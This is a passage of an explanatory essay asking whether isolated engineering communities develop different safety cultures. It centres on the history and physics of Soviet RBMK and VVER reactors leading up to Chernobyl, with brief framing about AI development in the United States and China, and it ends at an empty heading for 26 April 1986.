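# Do isolated engineering communities develop different safety cultures? Soviet reactors and aircraft, and AI in the United States and China

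## What isolation, safety culture and failure mode mean here

An organisation's safety culture is, roughly, how its people habitually deal with danger, including who may stop a job, what they report and which risks they dismiss. Engineers who work in separate countries with little contact may develop different safety cultures. The usual example is the Soviet Union, whose engineers built nuclear reactors and airliners largely apart from their Western counterparts for decades. The worst accident in nuclear power's history happened there, at Chernobyl in Ukraine, on 26 April 1986.

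People are now asking the question again about artificial intelligence (AI). In an interview with AI2050, a research programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding said the expectation that China will have the worst AI accidents comes partly from the memory of Chernobyl. He doubts it because China has a very good safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power.

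Late in 1983, Soviet engineers starting up new reactors found that the rods for shutting a reactor down could instead increase its power for a few seconds. The chief designer told the other plants with reactors of that type and promised to change the design, but did not. The defect was still there in April 1986, when it probably helped to destroy the Chernobyl reactor. This account comes from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that sets voluntary nuclear safety standards.

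Isolation from foreign engineers cannot fully explain this. Foreign engineers with access to the drawings might have objected, but the people who needed to know were all Soviet, and their own colleagues had told them.

### How a reactor works

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which a uranium nucleus splits and releases neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. If each fission leads on average to *k* more, the reactivity is (*k* − 1)/*k*. Power holds steady when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative. Operators adjust reactivity with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Inserting the rods quickly to stop the reaction is called a scram.

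Most Western reactors use water both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons, which split uranium far more readily when slow. If the water boils away, the reaction weakens. The VVER, the Soviet pressurised-water reactor, works the same way. The RBMK, the type at Chernobyl, slows its neutrons with graphite. Its water cools the fuel and also absorbs some neutrons. When that water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so power can rise and produce more steam. The void coefficient is how much reactivity changes for a given change in the share of steam ("void") in the coolant. If it is positive, boiling tends to speed up the reaction.

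Containment is a strong, sealed building meant to keep radioactive material in after an accident. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, these Soviet reactors had no secure containment "in the sense accepted in the West".

### Isolation

Isolation means the loss of contact between engineering communities through any of four channels: people, documents, hardware and trade, and outside inspection.

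Soviet mathematics shows how far a state can restrict the movement of people and documents. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* describes how the authorities opened foreign mail, decided who could travel, and had to approve any publication abroad. In 1936 the newspaper *Pravda* attacked Nikolai Luzin, a Moscow mathematician, for saving his main results for foreign journals. From then on his colleagues published almost exclusively in Russian and within the Soviet Union. Soviet and American mathematicians rarely wrote papers together until 1990.

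Documents can fail to travel in the other direction too. Sixteen days after the Chernobyl accident, a minister told the British Parliament that the Soviet Union had never received a safety assessment of this type of reactor by the Central Electricity Generating Board, the main English power producer (Hansard, the parliamentary record, 1986). Later that month, a second minister promised to release a 1976 report on the Russian graphite reactor by a British firm, the Nuclear Power Company (Hansard, 1986). The two answers seem to concern the same document, although they attribute it to different bodies. If so, British engineers had studied the design a decade before the accident, and the people running it never saw their report.

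Selling hardware abroad also spreads knowledge, because foreign buyers ask questions and set conditions. Soviet reactor engineers had some of this contact. *Soviet Energy Technologies* reports that by the late 1970s VVER reactors were running in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and that Finland, outside the Soviet bloc, had also bought some.

Outside inspection covers visits by a regulator, an international agency or peers. In a peer review, experienced staff from other plants give their opinion but have no power to punish. The IAEA's advisers thought that a competent independent review would surely have exposed the RBMK's defects. The reviewers need not have been foreign, since a Soviet body with enough standing could have done the work.

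Isolation therefore varies in degree and can change over time. The mathematician Polyak, whose recollections Borjas and Doran quote, thought the 1940s and early 1950s the worst period, 1955 to 1970 a golden age, and the years up to 1985 a slow decline.

A firm can also isolate itself from others in its own country. The *Organisational culture guide for inspectors*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), lists "impaired sharing and isolationism" as a warning sign. The worry is that a firm that thinks it is too different to learn from others will fall behind the industry without knowing it. Sugden (2024), in *Using Cultural "Warning Flags" within the Office for Nuclear Regulation*, gives the example of a company that uses security as an excuse for not sharing.

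### Safety culture, failure mode and three related terms

The IAEA's advisers coined "safety culture" after Chernobyl. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines it as the attitudes and characteristics, in organisations and individuals, that give nuclear safety the attention it deserves and put it ahead of everything else. By that definition safety culture is a good thing that a plant can lack, and the advisers concluded that Soviet plants lacked it. *What is safety culture?*, a page from RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, lists looser definitions, including "The way we do things around here", and warns that nobody has produced a universal one.

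A comparison between countries needs the looser sense, in which every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad. Safety culture here means the shared habits and priorities that determine how much attention an organisation gives to safety. Two building sites may have identical ladders and rulebooks, yet a labourer who stops work over a wobbly ladder may be thanked on one and considered difficult on the other. Written rules are therefore poor evidence of culture. People's own descriptions are poor evidence too, and the IAEA's advisers expected everyone in the industry to respond to their account of safety culture with "But this is what we do already". The problems people report and repair are better evidence.

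Safety cultures can differ without one being worse. Ding told AI2050 that American aviation improved partly because the system encourages and protects pilots and technicians who report mistakes. In China, fear of punishment kept people quiet. According to his early interviews, the authorities responded by punishing silence more heavily, and reporting became as rigorous as in the United States.

A failure mode is the particular way a system fails, as distinct from how often it fails. Two old cars may each break down twice a year, but the one whose brakes fade on long hills is more dangerous than the one that will not start in the cold. The distinction matters for culture because one bad habit can contribute to very different failures. In 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acidic water had leaked onto the lid of the reactor vessel and eaten through six inches of steel,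 leaving only a thin liner to hold back the coolant. Sugden notes that the American regulator had failed to put together information it already had. Slow corrosion has almost nothing in common, physically, with a power surge that destroys a reactor in seconds, but in both cases people had warnings and did not act on them.

Such a warning is often a precursor, a smaller event that reveals a weakness before that weakness causes a serious accident. A fuse that blows whenever someone switches on the kettle may be a precursor of a house fire. An accident at a Leningrad RBMK in 1975 was arguably a precursor of Chernobyl.

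Design philosophy means the standing assumptions behind a design. One gas cooker cuts off the gas when the flame goes out, while another relies on the cook to notice, and neither design contains a calculation error. The RBMK's designers assumed that a plant supplying a large share of the local grid should not stop abruptly. They reserved a full drop of all the rods for a total loss of power to the plant, and chose a controlled reduction in power for every other emergency. In a report that the IAEA reprinted, Soviet investigators objected that the designers had analysed an emergency system for its effect on electricity supply when its purpose was safety.

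Engineering communities in close contact also differ in safety philosophy. British gas-cooled reactors had no secondary containment. A minister explained in Hansard that this was because their coolant never becomes more than mildly radioactive. So an unusual design does not by itself prove isolation.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by working together and that nobody can fully write down, such as how dough feels when it is ready to bake. RBMK operators had to rely on experience and intuition at low power because their instruments showed little of what was happening inside the core. Manuals can't fully convey this kind of skill, so sharing documents across a border does not make up for keeping people from working together.

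### Three explanations and what they predict

If two communities develop different safety practices, one explanation is *drift*, in which isolation itself causes the difference. Engineers make many choices that have no single right answer and teach them to their juniors. Without visitors, they have no occasion to notice how their habits have come to differ from those of other engineers.

The best evidence for drift comes from mathematics, a field without production targets. Borjas and Doran counted Soviet and American papers from 1984 to 1989. Americans published about three times as many overall, but Soviet authors wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, roughly four times what their overall share would suggest. In statistics, they wrote only 0.06 for every American one. Borjas and Doran compare the two countries' mathematics to two dialects of one language, and put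 most of the difference down to history. Andrey Kolmogorov's school in Moscow drew gifted students into probability and related subjects for four decades, while John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard did the same for topology.

Even in this case, isolation was not the only influence on what mathematicians studied. Soviet funding was short in fields that needed equipment, which held back computer science. An American mathematician with Soviet contacts told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous because it meant massaging sensitive data. Quantum theory, meanwhile, ranked third in both countries. The mathematicians show that separated experts come to work on different things, but a preference for integral equations carries no safety risk, so it would take a further argument to show that separated experts also come to tolerate different levels of danger.

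The rival explanation, *institutions*, is that secrecy, production targets and weak regulators cause bad practice with or without isolation. Much of the Soviet record supports it. The IAEA's advisers described a regulator too weak to counter the pressure to produce, and Soviet investigators found that the managers of RBMK plants never learned the real causes of the 1975 accident. That secrecy was mainly between Soviet organisations, rather than between the Soviet Union and other countries.

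But open engineering communities can also tolerate known faults. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, reviewed 14 special inspections that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) carried out in 2010. It concluded that many of the events behind them happened because owners, and often the regulator, had tolerated problems they knew about. The owner of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, for example, stopped routinely replacing safety components before it had a new monitoring programme. A defender of the institutional explanation can reply that these were near-misses, that the regulator did investigate, and that a critical group was free to publish the results. That is a fair reply, but it changes the claim from whether people tolerate defects to how long they can do so without consequences.

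The last explanation, *convergence*, is that shared physics and shared reputation make practices more alike even when communities are isolated. Steel cracks in the same way in every country, so engineers who want machines that work should arrive at similar answers. Reputation adds a commercial motive. According to an NRC account, American utilities supported the nuclear industry's peer-review body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because the actions of any one utility affect all the rest. Ding similarly argues that one airline's crash damages the safety reputation of every carrier, which gives international industry associations a strong reason to help the weakest carriers.

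Physics and reputation can both make safety cultures converge, but under different conditions. Physics constrains isolated engineers too, but they learn from it slowly when serious accidents are rare. RBMKs, for example, ran for more than ten years with the faulty control rods. Reputation has an effect only where firms have enough contact to help or shame one another.

Because Soviet engineers were isolated and also lived under an authoritarian state, the telling cases are those in which the two conditions come apart.

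| Explanation | Isolated community in an open country | Connected community in an authoritarian country |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Practice diverges, and engineers do not notice where they lag | Practice stays close to that of foreign peers |
| Institutions | Safety is about as good as elsewhere, because press, courts and regulators expose problems | People hide warnings and leave defects in place despite foreign contacts |
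| Convergence | Engineers reach similar solutions to the same physical problems, perhaps later | Practice moves towards that of peers who fear for their own reputation |

A good safety record in a connected authoritarian country would count against the institutional explanation, but it could not separate drift from convergence, because both predict much the same outcome there. An isolated community in an open country would be a better test of drift against convergence. The explanations are also compatible. Drift might shape designs while institutions determine how long a bad design stays in use. Drift predicts different accidents, but not necessarily more of them.

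The Soviet case cannot settle the question alone, because all the suspected causes were present at once. Even a single finding can have more than one explanation. The Soviet rules in force when the authorities approved the design of Chernobyl's fourth reactor already required a system that would end the chain reaction quickly and reliably. The designers knew the right principle, broke it, and met no effective resistance, which looks like a failure of institutions. Yet the accident's investigators also complained that the designers had ignored the philosophy of layered protection, including containment, that engineers abroad had widely applied in the 1960s and 1970s. That looks more like a result of isolation or thrift. The investigators also blamed chronically outdated computers, which could have resulted from trade barriers or domestic funding.

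Nobody can rerun Soviet history with closed borders and a strong regulator to see how much each mattered. China and India help separate the effects of isolation from those of authoritarian government, though neither does so cleanly. China has had an authoritarian government and close foreign contact in aviation and nuclear power, while India is a democracy whose nuclear programme lost most of its foreign suppliers after a bomb test in 1974.

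## How Soviet power reactors came to be designed differently, 1945 to 1975

The Soviet nuclear power industry began as a bomb programme. *Nuclear Technopolitics in the Soviet Union and Beyond* (Guth, Lüscher and Richers, 2018) recounts how Soviet physicists tested their first weapon in 1949 with help from captive German scientists and from intelligence about the American Manhattan Project. The programme needed plutonium, which forms inside a running reactor, and a reactor built as a stack of graphite with water-cooled tubes through it makes plutonium well. American engineers had built similar reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, during the Second World War, and the site kept using such reactors until the late 1980s. So Soviet and American engineers began with similar designs, probably in part because of Soviet spying.

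Soviet engineers then adapted the graphite reactor to make electricity. Semenov traced the steps in *Nuclear power in the Soviet Union* (1983). He had worked at the first station, at Obninsk near Moscow, from its opening in 1954, and by 1983 he headed the IAEA's department of nuclear energy and safety. After Obninsk came a 600-megawatt plant in Siberia and two smaller units at Beloyarsk in the Urals. The 1,000-megawatt RBMK came next, and the first one started near Leningrad in 1973. The VVER developed separately. Its prototype, at Novo-Voronezh in southern Russia, reached full power in 1964, and a 440-megawatt version followed in the early 1970s.

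American power companies meanwhile settled on reactors that use ordinary water to slow the neutrons. The nuclear engineer Alvin Weinberg argued that this owed much to submarines, because the navy had paid early on for a reactor to drive them, and to later government policy on licensing and exports. Safety was not among these reasons, so if he was right, American reactors lose power when their water boils away largely as a by-product of naval spending. Canada developed heavy-water reactors and Britain gas-cooled ones, despite plenty of contact with American engineers.

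### Why the Soviet Union favoured the RBMK

The Soviet Union had plenty of fuel, but most of it was far from where it was needed. According to Semenov, about 80 per cent of the country's energy resources were in the east, while 75 per cent of its people and power users were in the European part. Fuel hauled west made up about 40 per cent of rail freight. Oil and gas were also worth more abroad. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, told Nuclear Engineering International that the state wanted nuclear plants to free Siberian oil and gas for export, because it badly needed the money.

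In the second half of the 1960s, Soviet planners chose to develop both the VVER and the RBMK. Semenov's stated reason was that relying on a single type would have been too risky, but manufacturing mattered at least as much. A VVER core sits inside one thick steel vessel that has to hold very hot water under high pressure. Only specialised factories can forge such a vessel, and it has to travel by rail, which according to Power Magazine limited its diameter to about 4.5 metres. Instead of a single pressure vessel, an RBMK has about 1,700 separate pressure tubes that hold its fuel. Existing Soviet factories could make these tubes and the other main parts, and designers could build a bigger reactor by adding more tubes.

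The tubes also let operators refuel the reactor without stopping it, one tube at a time, and vary how much plutonium the fuel produced. Soviet planners wanted plutonium for breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they burn, and expected breeders to take over within a few decades. According to *Soviet Energy Technologies*, the Chernobyl and Smolensk stations were originally going to have VVERs. A giant factory called Atommash was supposed to make VVER vessels on an assembly line, but it had problems, and the share of RBMKs grew. RBMKs produced 64.5 per cent of Soviet nuclear electricity in 1980.

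These reasons mostly concern cost and industrial capacity, and they would have applied even in a country with open borders. But a country that traded freely could have ordered pressure vessels abroad, so isolation in the form of trade barriers may have pushed the Soviet Union towards the RBMK. In the 1970s, Soviet officials approached Japanese firms about buying reactors built to Soviet specifications.

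### A ministry with no outside critics

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was given a deliberately dull name, was behind the programme. It ran the nuclear weapons complex, with its own cities that outsiders needed a permit to enter, and most of the country's leading nuclear institutes belonged to it. These included the bureau that designed the RBMK and the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which supervised the science. Steinberg admired what the ministry had achieved but thought its "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition" had made it arrogant.

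He has a stake in the matter, since his colleagues at Chernobyl took much of the blame for the accident. But he also led the Soviet commission whose findings the IAEA reprinted, and he experienced the immunity himself. When his commission, working for the state regulator, asked the design bureau and the Kurchatov Institute for the recordings from the destroyed reactor, both refused. He found the data among the evidence from the criminal trial.

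Before the accident the regulators were even weaker. Three separate bodies supervised engineering, nuclear safety and radiation. The first general safety regulations for nuclear plants came into force only in 1973, the year the first RBMK started up, so its designers did most of their work without them. The regulations stated what a plant had to achieve and usually left the method to the designers. Nobody outside the system could object in public.

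Secrecy also separated the people who designed reactors from the people who operated them. Most operators came from the electricity industry, and the weapons ministry withheld some details of how their reactors worked, treating them as military secrets.

### The void coefficient, worked through

The RBMK's void coefficient shows what an outside critic might have questioned. Calculations made after the accident, which the IAEA's advisers published in 1992, put it at between +2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and +2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for each percentage point of steam, once the reactor had settled into normal refuelling. If all the cooling water turned to steam, the reactivity added would therefore be:

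- at the lower figure, 100 × 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.020
- at the higher figure, 100 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.025

The advisers also gave the total as four to five times the delayed neutron fraction (β). That makes β about 0.005 for this reactor, or one neutron in 200.

Nearly all the neutrons from a fission, called prompt neutrons, come out at once. The remaining fraction, β, comes out later, as the fragments of the split nucleus decay, with delays from a fraction of a second to about a minute. These few delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable. When reactivity is positive but well below β, the prompt neutrons cannot sustain the chain reaction without the delayed ones, so power climbs over many seconds or minutes, and operators and control rods have time to act.

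Each fission leads on average to *k* more, and the prompt neutrons account for *k*(1 − β) of them. The prompt neutrons can sustain the chain reaction without the delayed neutrons when *k*(1 − β) = 1, which rearranges to (*k* − 1)/*k* = β. The left-hand side is the reactivity, so the threshold is a reactivity of β. Engineers call this threshold prompt criticality.

Above it, power grows extremely fast. In a graphite reactor, one generation of prompt neutrons takes very roughly a thousandth of a second. With a reactivity of 2β, or 0.01, each generation is about half a per cent larger than the one before, so after a thousand generations, or one second, the power would be about 150 times higher if nothing else changed the reactivity. The RBMK's emergency rods needed 18 seconds to insert fully from the top. They also had a separate fault that could briefly add reactivity as they entered. A steam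 increase worth four or five β would raise the power far too fast for those rods to stop it.

A steady reactor could reach the threshold without losing all its water. Dividing 0.005 by the coefficient gives 20 to 25, so a rise of 20 to 25 percentage points in the share of steam could be enough.

That calculation leaves out the important effect of fuel temperature. As fuel heats up it absorbs more neutrons, which lowers reactivity, and at normal power this outweighed the effect of the steam. An RBMK at full load was therefore fairly stable. At low power, with most of the control rods withdrawn, the effect of the steam could be the larger of the two, making the reactor unstable.

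The coefficient also changed as the fuel burned. With fresh fuel it was negative, at −1.3 × 10⁻⁴, partly because the first load included fixed absorbers. The designers allowed operators to remove these over time so that the fuel could stay in longer, and the coefficient became positive. More highly enriched fuel and permanent absorbers could have kept it low. The RBMK's design documents gave a negative value for both the first load and normal running.

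Steinberg said the designers knew about the positive void coefficient before the first RBMK started, and that Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who had led the bomb project, considered such a coefficient unacceptable in any reactor.

Like the Soviet RBMK, Canada's heavy-water reactors have a positive void coefficient. Canadian designers eventually compensated for it with two independent shutdown systems, each fast enough to stop the reactor on its own. The RBMK was unusual in how large the effect was and how slowly its control rods moved.

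### Preventing accidents or surviving them

The VVER did not have this problem, but the early VVERs also lacked protection that Western engineers expected. INSP's *Program Overview*, written in the late 1990s for an American programme that helped former Soviet countries improve their reactors, allows a comparison. The RBMK entry on containment draws on the IAEA's advisers.

| Design | Containment | Emergency core cooling |
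|---|---|---|
| RBMK-1000 | Separate compartments around parts of the cooling circuit, none around the whole | Present, but below international standards |
| VVER-440/230, the earliest standard model | Limited | Virtually none |
| VVER-440/213 | A tower of water trays that condenses escaping steam | Present |
| VVER-1000 | A full containment building | Present |

The same engineering community designed both reactor types, so the limited protection they shared is better evidence of its safety culture than the void coefficient is. An American government delegation that toured Soviet plants in 1970 reported that Soviet engineers focused on making components reliable, with generous margins, and on stopping small failures from growing. It said they did not add backups for accidents they considered virtually impossible, and that in many cases "unlikely events are not designed for".

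Soviet and Western designers disagreed mainly about whether to plan for the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Western designers assumed that the biggest pipe in the cooling circuit might break completely, and sized their containment and emergency cooling for that. A Soviet article of 1971 called the sudden rupture of a properly designed, made and inspected large pipe extremely unlikely. In 1983 Semenov went further, writing that a serious loss-of-coolant accident was "practically impossible" in the RBMK because it divided its cooling water among more than a thousand separate channels.

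This approach has some merit. Spending money on better pipes prevents accidents, and a burst in one small channel is easier to deal with than a burst in the main pipe of a VVER. But the argument depends on channels failing one at a time. The compartment around an RBMK core could withstand the steam from about two burst channels. Steam from more than that would lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate, which would tear open all the other channels.

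*Soviet Energy Technologies*, written before Chernobyl, describes the Soviet view as more casual about safety but says there was not yet any way to judge which side was right. It compares the programme to "a kind of experiment inflicted on the Russian people", from which Americans could learn whichever side proved right. Few serious accidents had happened anywhere, so neither community had much evidence with which to correct the other.

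The RBMK also relied less on automation. At low power, an operator might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. The reactivity margin, roughly the number of control rods' worth of absorber still in the core, was very important for safety, but a computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, and the automatic protection system did not use it. Operators could also disable some safety systems by connecting a wire between two terminals, and in some circumstances the procedures allowed this. The IAEA's advisers objected that preventing a runaway depended on quick human action when it should have been automatic.

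The Soviet answer was to train operators well. In *Sonja Schmid on Chernobyl* (2016), an interview in East European Film Bulletin, the historian said this was partly a way of coping with bad instruments. An alarm did not necessarily mean that something was wrong, so operators had to judge for themselves. She thought that everyday Soviet life, in which even buying groceries took some ingenuity, had made people good at finding workarounds. That skill is useful in a control room with faulty equipment, but it is dangerous when operators have not been told the reason for a written limit.

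American operators improvised too. Schmid cited the anthropologist Constance Perin, who watched control rooms in the United States and found operators constantly working around the flaws in their plants. Soviet operators probably differed only in improvising more, since their plants' designs left more for them to make up for.

### How isolated were the designers?

INSP's overview names the "historical isolation" of Soviet designers, operators and regulators as the most significant cause of their reactors' safety problems, ahead of the pressure for cheap electricity. The record of contact between 1955 and 1975 only partly fits this claim.

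Soviet nuclear researchers were isolated until the mid-1950s. In 1955, some whose work had been secret attended a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy (Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, 2024). Fabian Lüscher, in *The Nuclear Spirit of Geneva*, calls what followed a "limited internationalization", but Time's *Monster Conference* (1958) credited the 1955 meeting with ending the secrecy around uranium reactor technology. In 1956 the Soviet Union turned a classified laboratory at Dubna into an international institute, which from 1959 exchanged visits with CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva.

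Technical literature crossed the border in both directions. Soviet planners knew the Western literature on reactor economics, and one of them published in an IAEA journal in 1972. A New York publisher sold English translations of the main Soviet journal, and the CIA filed copies. The February issue of the translation, *Soviet Atomic Energy* (1976), included a paper on building large reactors by Dollezhal and Emelyanov, two of the RBMK's leading designers, and another on starting up the second Leningrad unit. Soviet engineers also presented a paper on the RBMK, *Uranium-graphite reactor development in the USSR* (1977), at a conference in Salzburg.

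Visits were less informative. The Americans who came in 1970 heard nothing about the RBMK, and were astonished a year later when the Soviet Union announced a finished 1,000-megawatt design. *Soviet Energy Technologies* speculates that the hosts did not want to publicise the reactor because a rival Soviet organisation was developing it. In June 1973 the two governments agreed to cooperate on atomic energy, but the agreement covered fusion, breeder reactors and basic physics, so American engineers who worked with Soviet colleagues under it had no particular reason to ask about the RBMK.

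Contact with foreign engineers did not always lead to criticism of Soviet designs. According to the Financial Times, British engineers who toured Soviet plants in 1975 were very impressed with the RBMK and found ideas in it for their own programme.

News of failures rarely crossed the border. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Maiak plutonium plant in the Urals, and the authorities kept it secret from Soviet citizens and foreigners for decades. When foreign experts tried to reconstruct the Chernobyl accident in 1986, they found the published data on the RBMK incomplete. A reader in New York could have learned how the reactor worked and how cheaply it ran, but would have had trouble finding out where it was weak. Soviet designers were therefore less isolated than INSP's overview implies, at least in physics and economics. The secrecy about failures cut off most Soviet operators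 as much as it did foreigners.

### Loviisa

Finland is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Its Loviisa plant, east of Helsinki, has two VVER-440 reactors, which started up in 1977 and 1980. The Soviet Union supplied the reactors and turbines, but Finnish engineers, who also dealt with Western suppliers, decided what to build around them.

Between 1967 and 1970, Finnish and Soviet negotiators found that Finnish safety requirements differed in several respects from Soviet practice, according to *Operations experience in Finland* (Sjoblom and Toivola, 1986). Finland wanted a gas-tight containment that could cope with a complete break in the main cooling pipe. This was difficult because the VVER's six horizontal steam generators made the building unusually wide, and some Soviet components would not have survived the conditions inside an ordinary containment after an accident. Redesigning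 them would have taken too long, so the engineers chose a containment with large stores of ice, which would condense the steam and keep the pressure down. The containment's manufacturers used licences from the American firm Westinghouse, and the safety and control systems were Western, according to *History*, a page from the plant's owner, Fortum.

The Finns also asked for four sets of emergency cooling pumps, each able to do the whole job alone, and for much more automation than the equivalent Soviet plants had. Sjoblom and Toivola credited Soviet designers with making many components larger than Western manufacturers would have, so that disturbances developed more slowly and the equipment was under less strain. By 1986 each reactor was shutting down unexpectedly less than once a year. Loviisa is still running, with a licence until 2050.

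The plant also added instruments to detect hydrogen and radiation, among other changes, in response to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The IAEA's Director General wrote in the foreword to his advisers' 1992 review that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of that accident, including the need for better operator training.

Loviisa is good evidence that Soviet hardware could be part of a plant that met Western standards. It is weaker evidence about isolation, because Finland had both foreign contacts and the freedom to buy elsewhere. Contact alone did not get a full containment for the East European countries that bought the VVER-440. Their engineers also talked to Soviet engineers, but those countries were a captive market.

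The Finnish demands may have had some influence on Soviet planners, who gave the next VVER at Novo-Voronezh, the first of 1,000 megawatts, a containment building. No earlier Soviet VVER had one. *Soviet Energy Technologies* suggests that closer dealings with foreign specialists had made Soviet engineers more aware of safety, but by the late 1970s officials also wanted to build reactors on the edges of cities, which was reason enough to enclose them. The RBMK's designers never had to satisfy a foreign buyer because, as Argonne National Laboratory noted, no RBMK operated outside the former Soviet Union.

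## Accident warnings that were not acted on, 1975 to 1986

Nikolai Steinberg's commission concluded, in a report that the IAEA reprinted, that Soviet engineers had known about every defect in the RBMK's control and shutdown system before the Chernobyl accident. Isolation can explain why people repeat an accident they were never told about, but it is a poor explanation when they knew about the danger and did nothing.

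### Leningrad, 1975

The first RBMK, near Leningrad, was partly a test bed. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) draws mostly on memoirs. According to one of them, 2,500 technical decisions changed the original plans during construction and start-up. In 1972 Anatoly Aleksandrov, the project's scientific head, told the builders that the country needed to get the first unit running quickly so that it could correct mistakes before building the rest.

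In the early hours of 30 November 1975, the shift was taking one of the unit's two turbines out of service and had cut the reactor to half power. An engineer disconnected the wrong turbine, which was still carrying its full load, and the automatic protection shut the reactor down. The operators then tried to restart it. Xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, builds up in a reactor for some hours after a shutdown, and operators have to withdraw control rods to compensate. The reactivity margin fell well below the equivalent of 15 rods. Power surged in one part of the core and destroyed a fuel channel, and radioactive material escaped.

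Vitaly Abakumov, an engineer on shift that night, thinks strict obedience to the rules would have prevented any serious accident. Yusov and colleagues also stress one senior operator's role and the priority Soviet plants gave to output targets. The weapons ministry's specialists concentrated on the reactor. In May 1976 the ministry's commission recorded that the shutdown system had to act fast enough to cancel the reactivity that steam would add. The Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster system, but the designers had still not installed one in April 1986.

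They did make smaller changes, raising the share of uranium-235 in the fuel from 1.8 to 2 per cent and adding automatic control of separate parts of the core. Even so, as the fuel burned, the reactivity that steam could add again approached 5β, five times the threshold for prompt criticality. A new rule required the chief engineer's permission to run with a margin below 26 rods, and a shutdown if it fell below 15. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff at all the RBMK plants thought the rule was meant to help them keep power evenly spread through the core. Their documents did not mention that the shutdown system might fail at a low margin. Dyatlov went to prison over the accident and was defending himself, but the IAEA's advisers agree with him on this point.

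The official cause of the Leningrad accident, a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel, hardly fits the ministry commission's recommendations. In his memoir *Jak jsme připravovali výbuch Černobylu* (2005, in Czech translation), Borec recalls that he and other operating staff from the unfinished Chernobyl plant went to Leningrad for training that same month, though he did not see the accident. Some Chernobyl engineers may therefore have heard about it from colleagues, but hearsay could not replace an official account of the cause. Because the cause was kept from other Soviet plants, an open border would not necessarily have helped.

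The designers' safety analysis had assumed that if a large pipe broke and the core lost its water, reactivity would rise to 2β and then fall until the reactor shut itself down. They had therefore not considered how to stop the reactor after such a leak. Calculations in 1980 showed that reactivity would rise to 5β and would not then fall. A study by the design institute that year found that a smaller reactivity margin made the void coefficient more positive, and that at low power some rods could be tens of times as effective as others.

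### How the shutdown rods could raise the power

In November and December 1983, physicists were starting up two new reactors, Ignalina Unit 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl Unit 4. They found that when fully withdrawn control rods began to move into the core, reactivity could rise before it fell. Engineers call this a positive scram.

Each rod had an absorber of boron carbide, with a 4.5-metre length of graphite, the displacer, hanging below it. When operators raised the absorber, the displacer took the place of water in the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the arrangement wasted fewer of them. But the core was 7 metres high, and the displacer did not fill it. The fault appeared as follows:

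1. With the rod fully withdrawn, the absorber was above the core. The displacer sat in the middle, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.
2. On a scram, the rod moved down at 0.4 metres per second, and the absorber began to enter the top of the core, where it reduced reactivity.
3. At the same time, the displacer pushed the water out of the bottom 1.25 metres. Graphite replaced a stronger absorber there, so reactivity rose.
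4. After about three seconds (1.25 ÷ 0.4), the displacer reached the bottom, and it had no more water to push out.

The net result depended on where in the core most of the neutrons were. Because an RBMK core is so tall, its top and bottom can behave almost like separate reactors, especially with a lot of xenon in between. In some conditions a layer only 0.7 metres deep could sustain a chain reaction by itself. The number of rods already partly inserted also mattered, because their absorbers could start to work at once. Research after the accident gave these results:

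| Reactivity margin | Effect of a scram in the first seconds |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strong reduction in reactivity |
| About 15 rods | Reduction of less than β in six seconds |
| 7 rods | Increase in reactivity, lasting eight seconds |

An operator who kept exactly to the minimum of 15 rods therefore had a shutdown system that did little for six seconds. In 1965 the designers planned absorbers and displacers 7 metres long, enough to cover the whole core, which would have avoided the problem. They later shortened most of the absorbers to 6 metres and then to 5.

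The Kurchatov Institute considered the effect extremely dangerous. In a December 1983 letter, it described a reactor dropping to half power when one turbine trips, much as Leningrad's had, and warned, "It seems likely that a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". The start-up teams proposed new rods without the lower column of water, and a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely until the new ones were ready.

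In February 1984 the design institute wrote that it intended to limit withdrawn control rods to 150 of the 211, with the others at least half a metre into the core. Nobody put this limit into the operating rules. Steinberg's commission found that it would in any case have permitted a margin of only three to five rods, when the existing rules required 15. The designers apparently knew of the fault but had not worked out how bad it could be. According to the IAEA's advisers, many people also thought that the conditions in which it mattered would never occur.

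Accounts differ on whether anyone warned the plants. David Mosey, who has written a book on reactor accidents, says in Nuclear Engineering International that nobody told the operating community, whereas the IAEA's advisers say that the chief designer informed the other RBMK plants. Both may be largely right. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents* reports that the designers wrote to Chernobyl's management to warn them about the control rods, and that nobody answered the letter. The managers could easily have received it without the operators knowing, since the letter led to no change in the operators' instructions.

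This time the warning reached people with the power to act. Within about six weeks of the accident, the authorities announced extra fixed absorbers, a minimum margin of 30 rods, and a new upper stop that kept the rods 1.2 metres inside the core. Engineers had proposed similar changes to the rods years earlier.

### 26 April 1986

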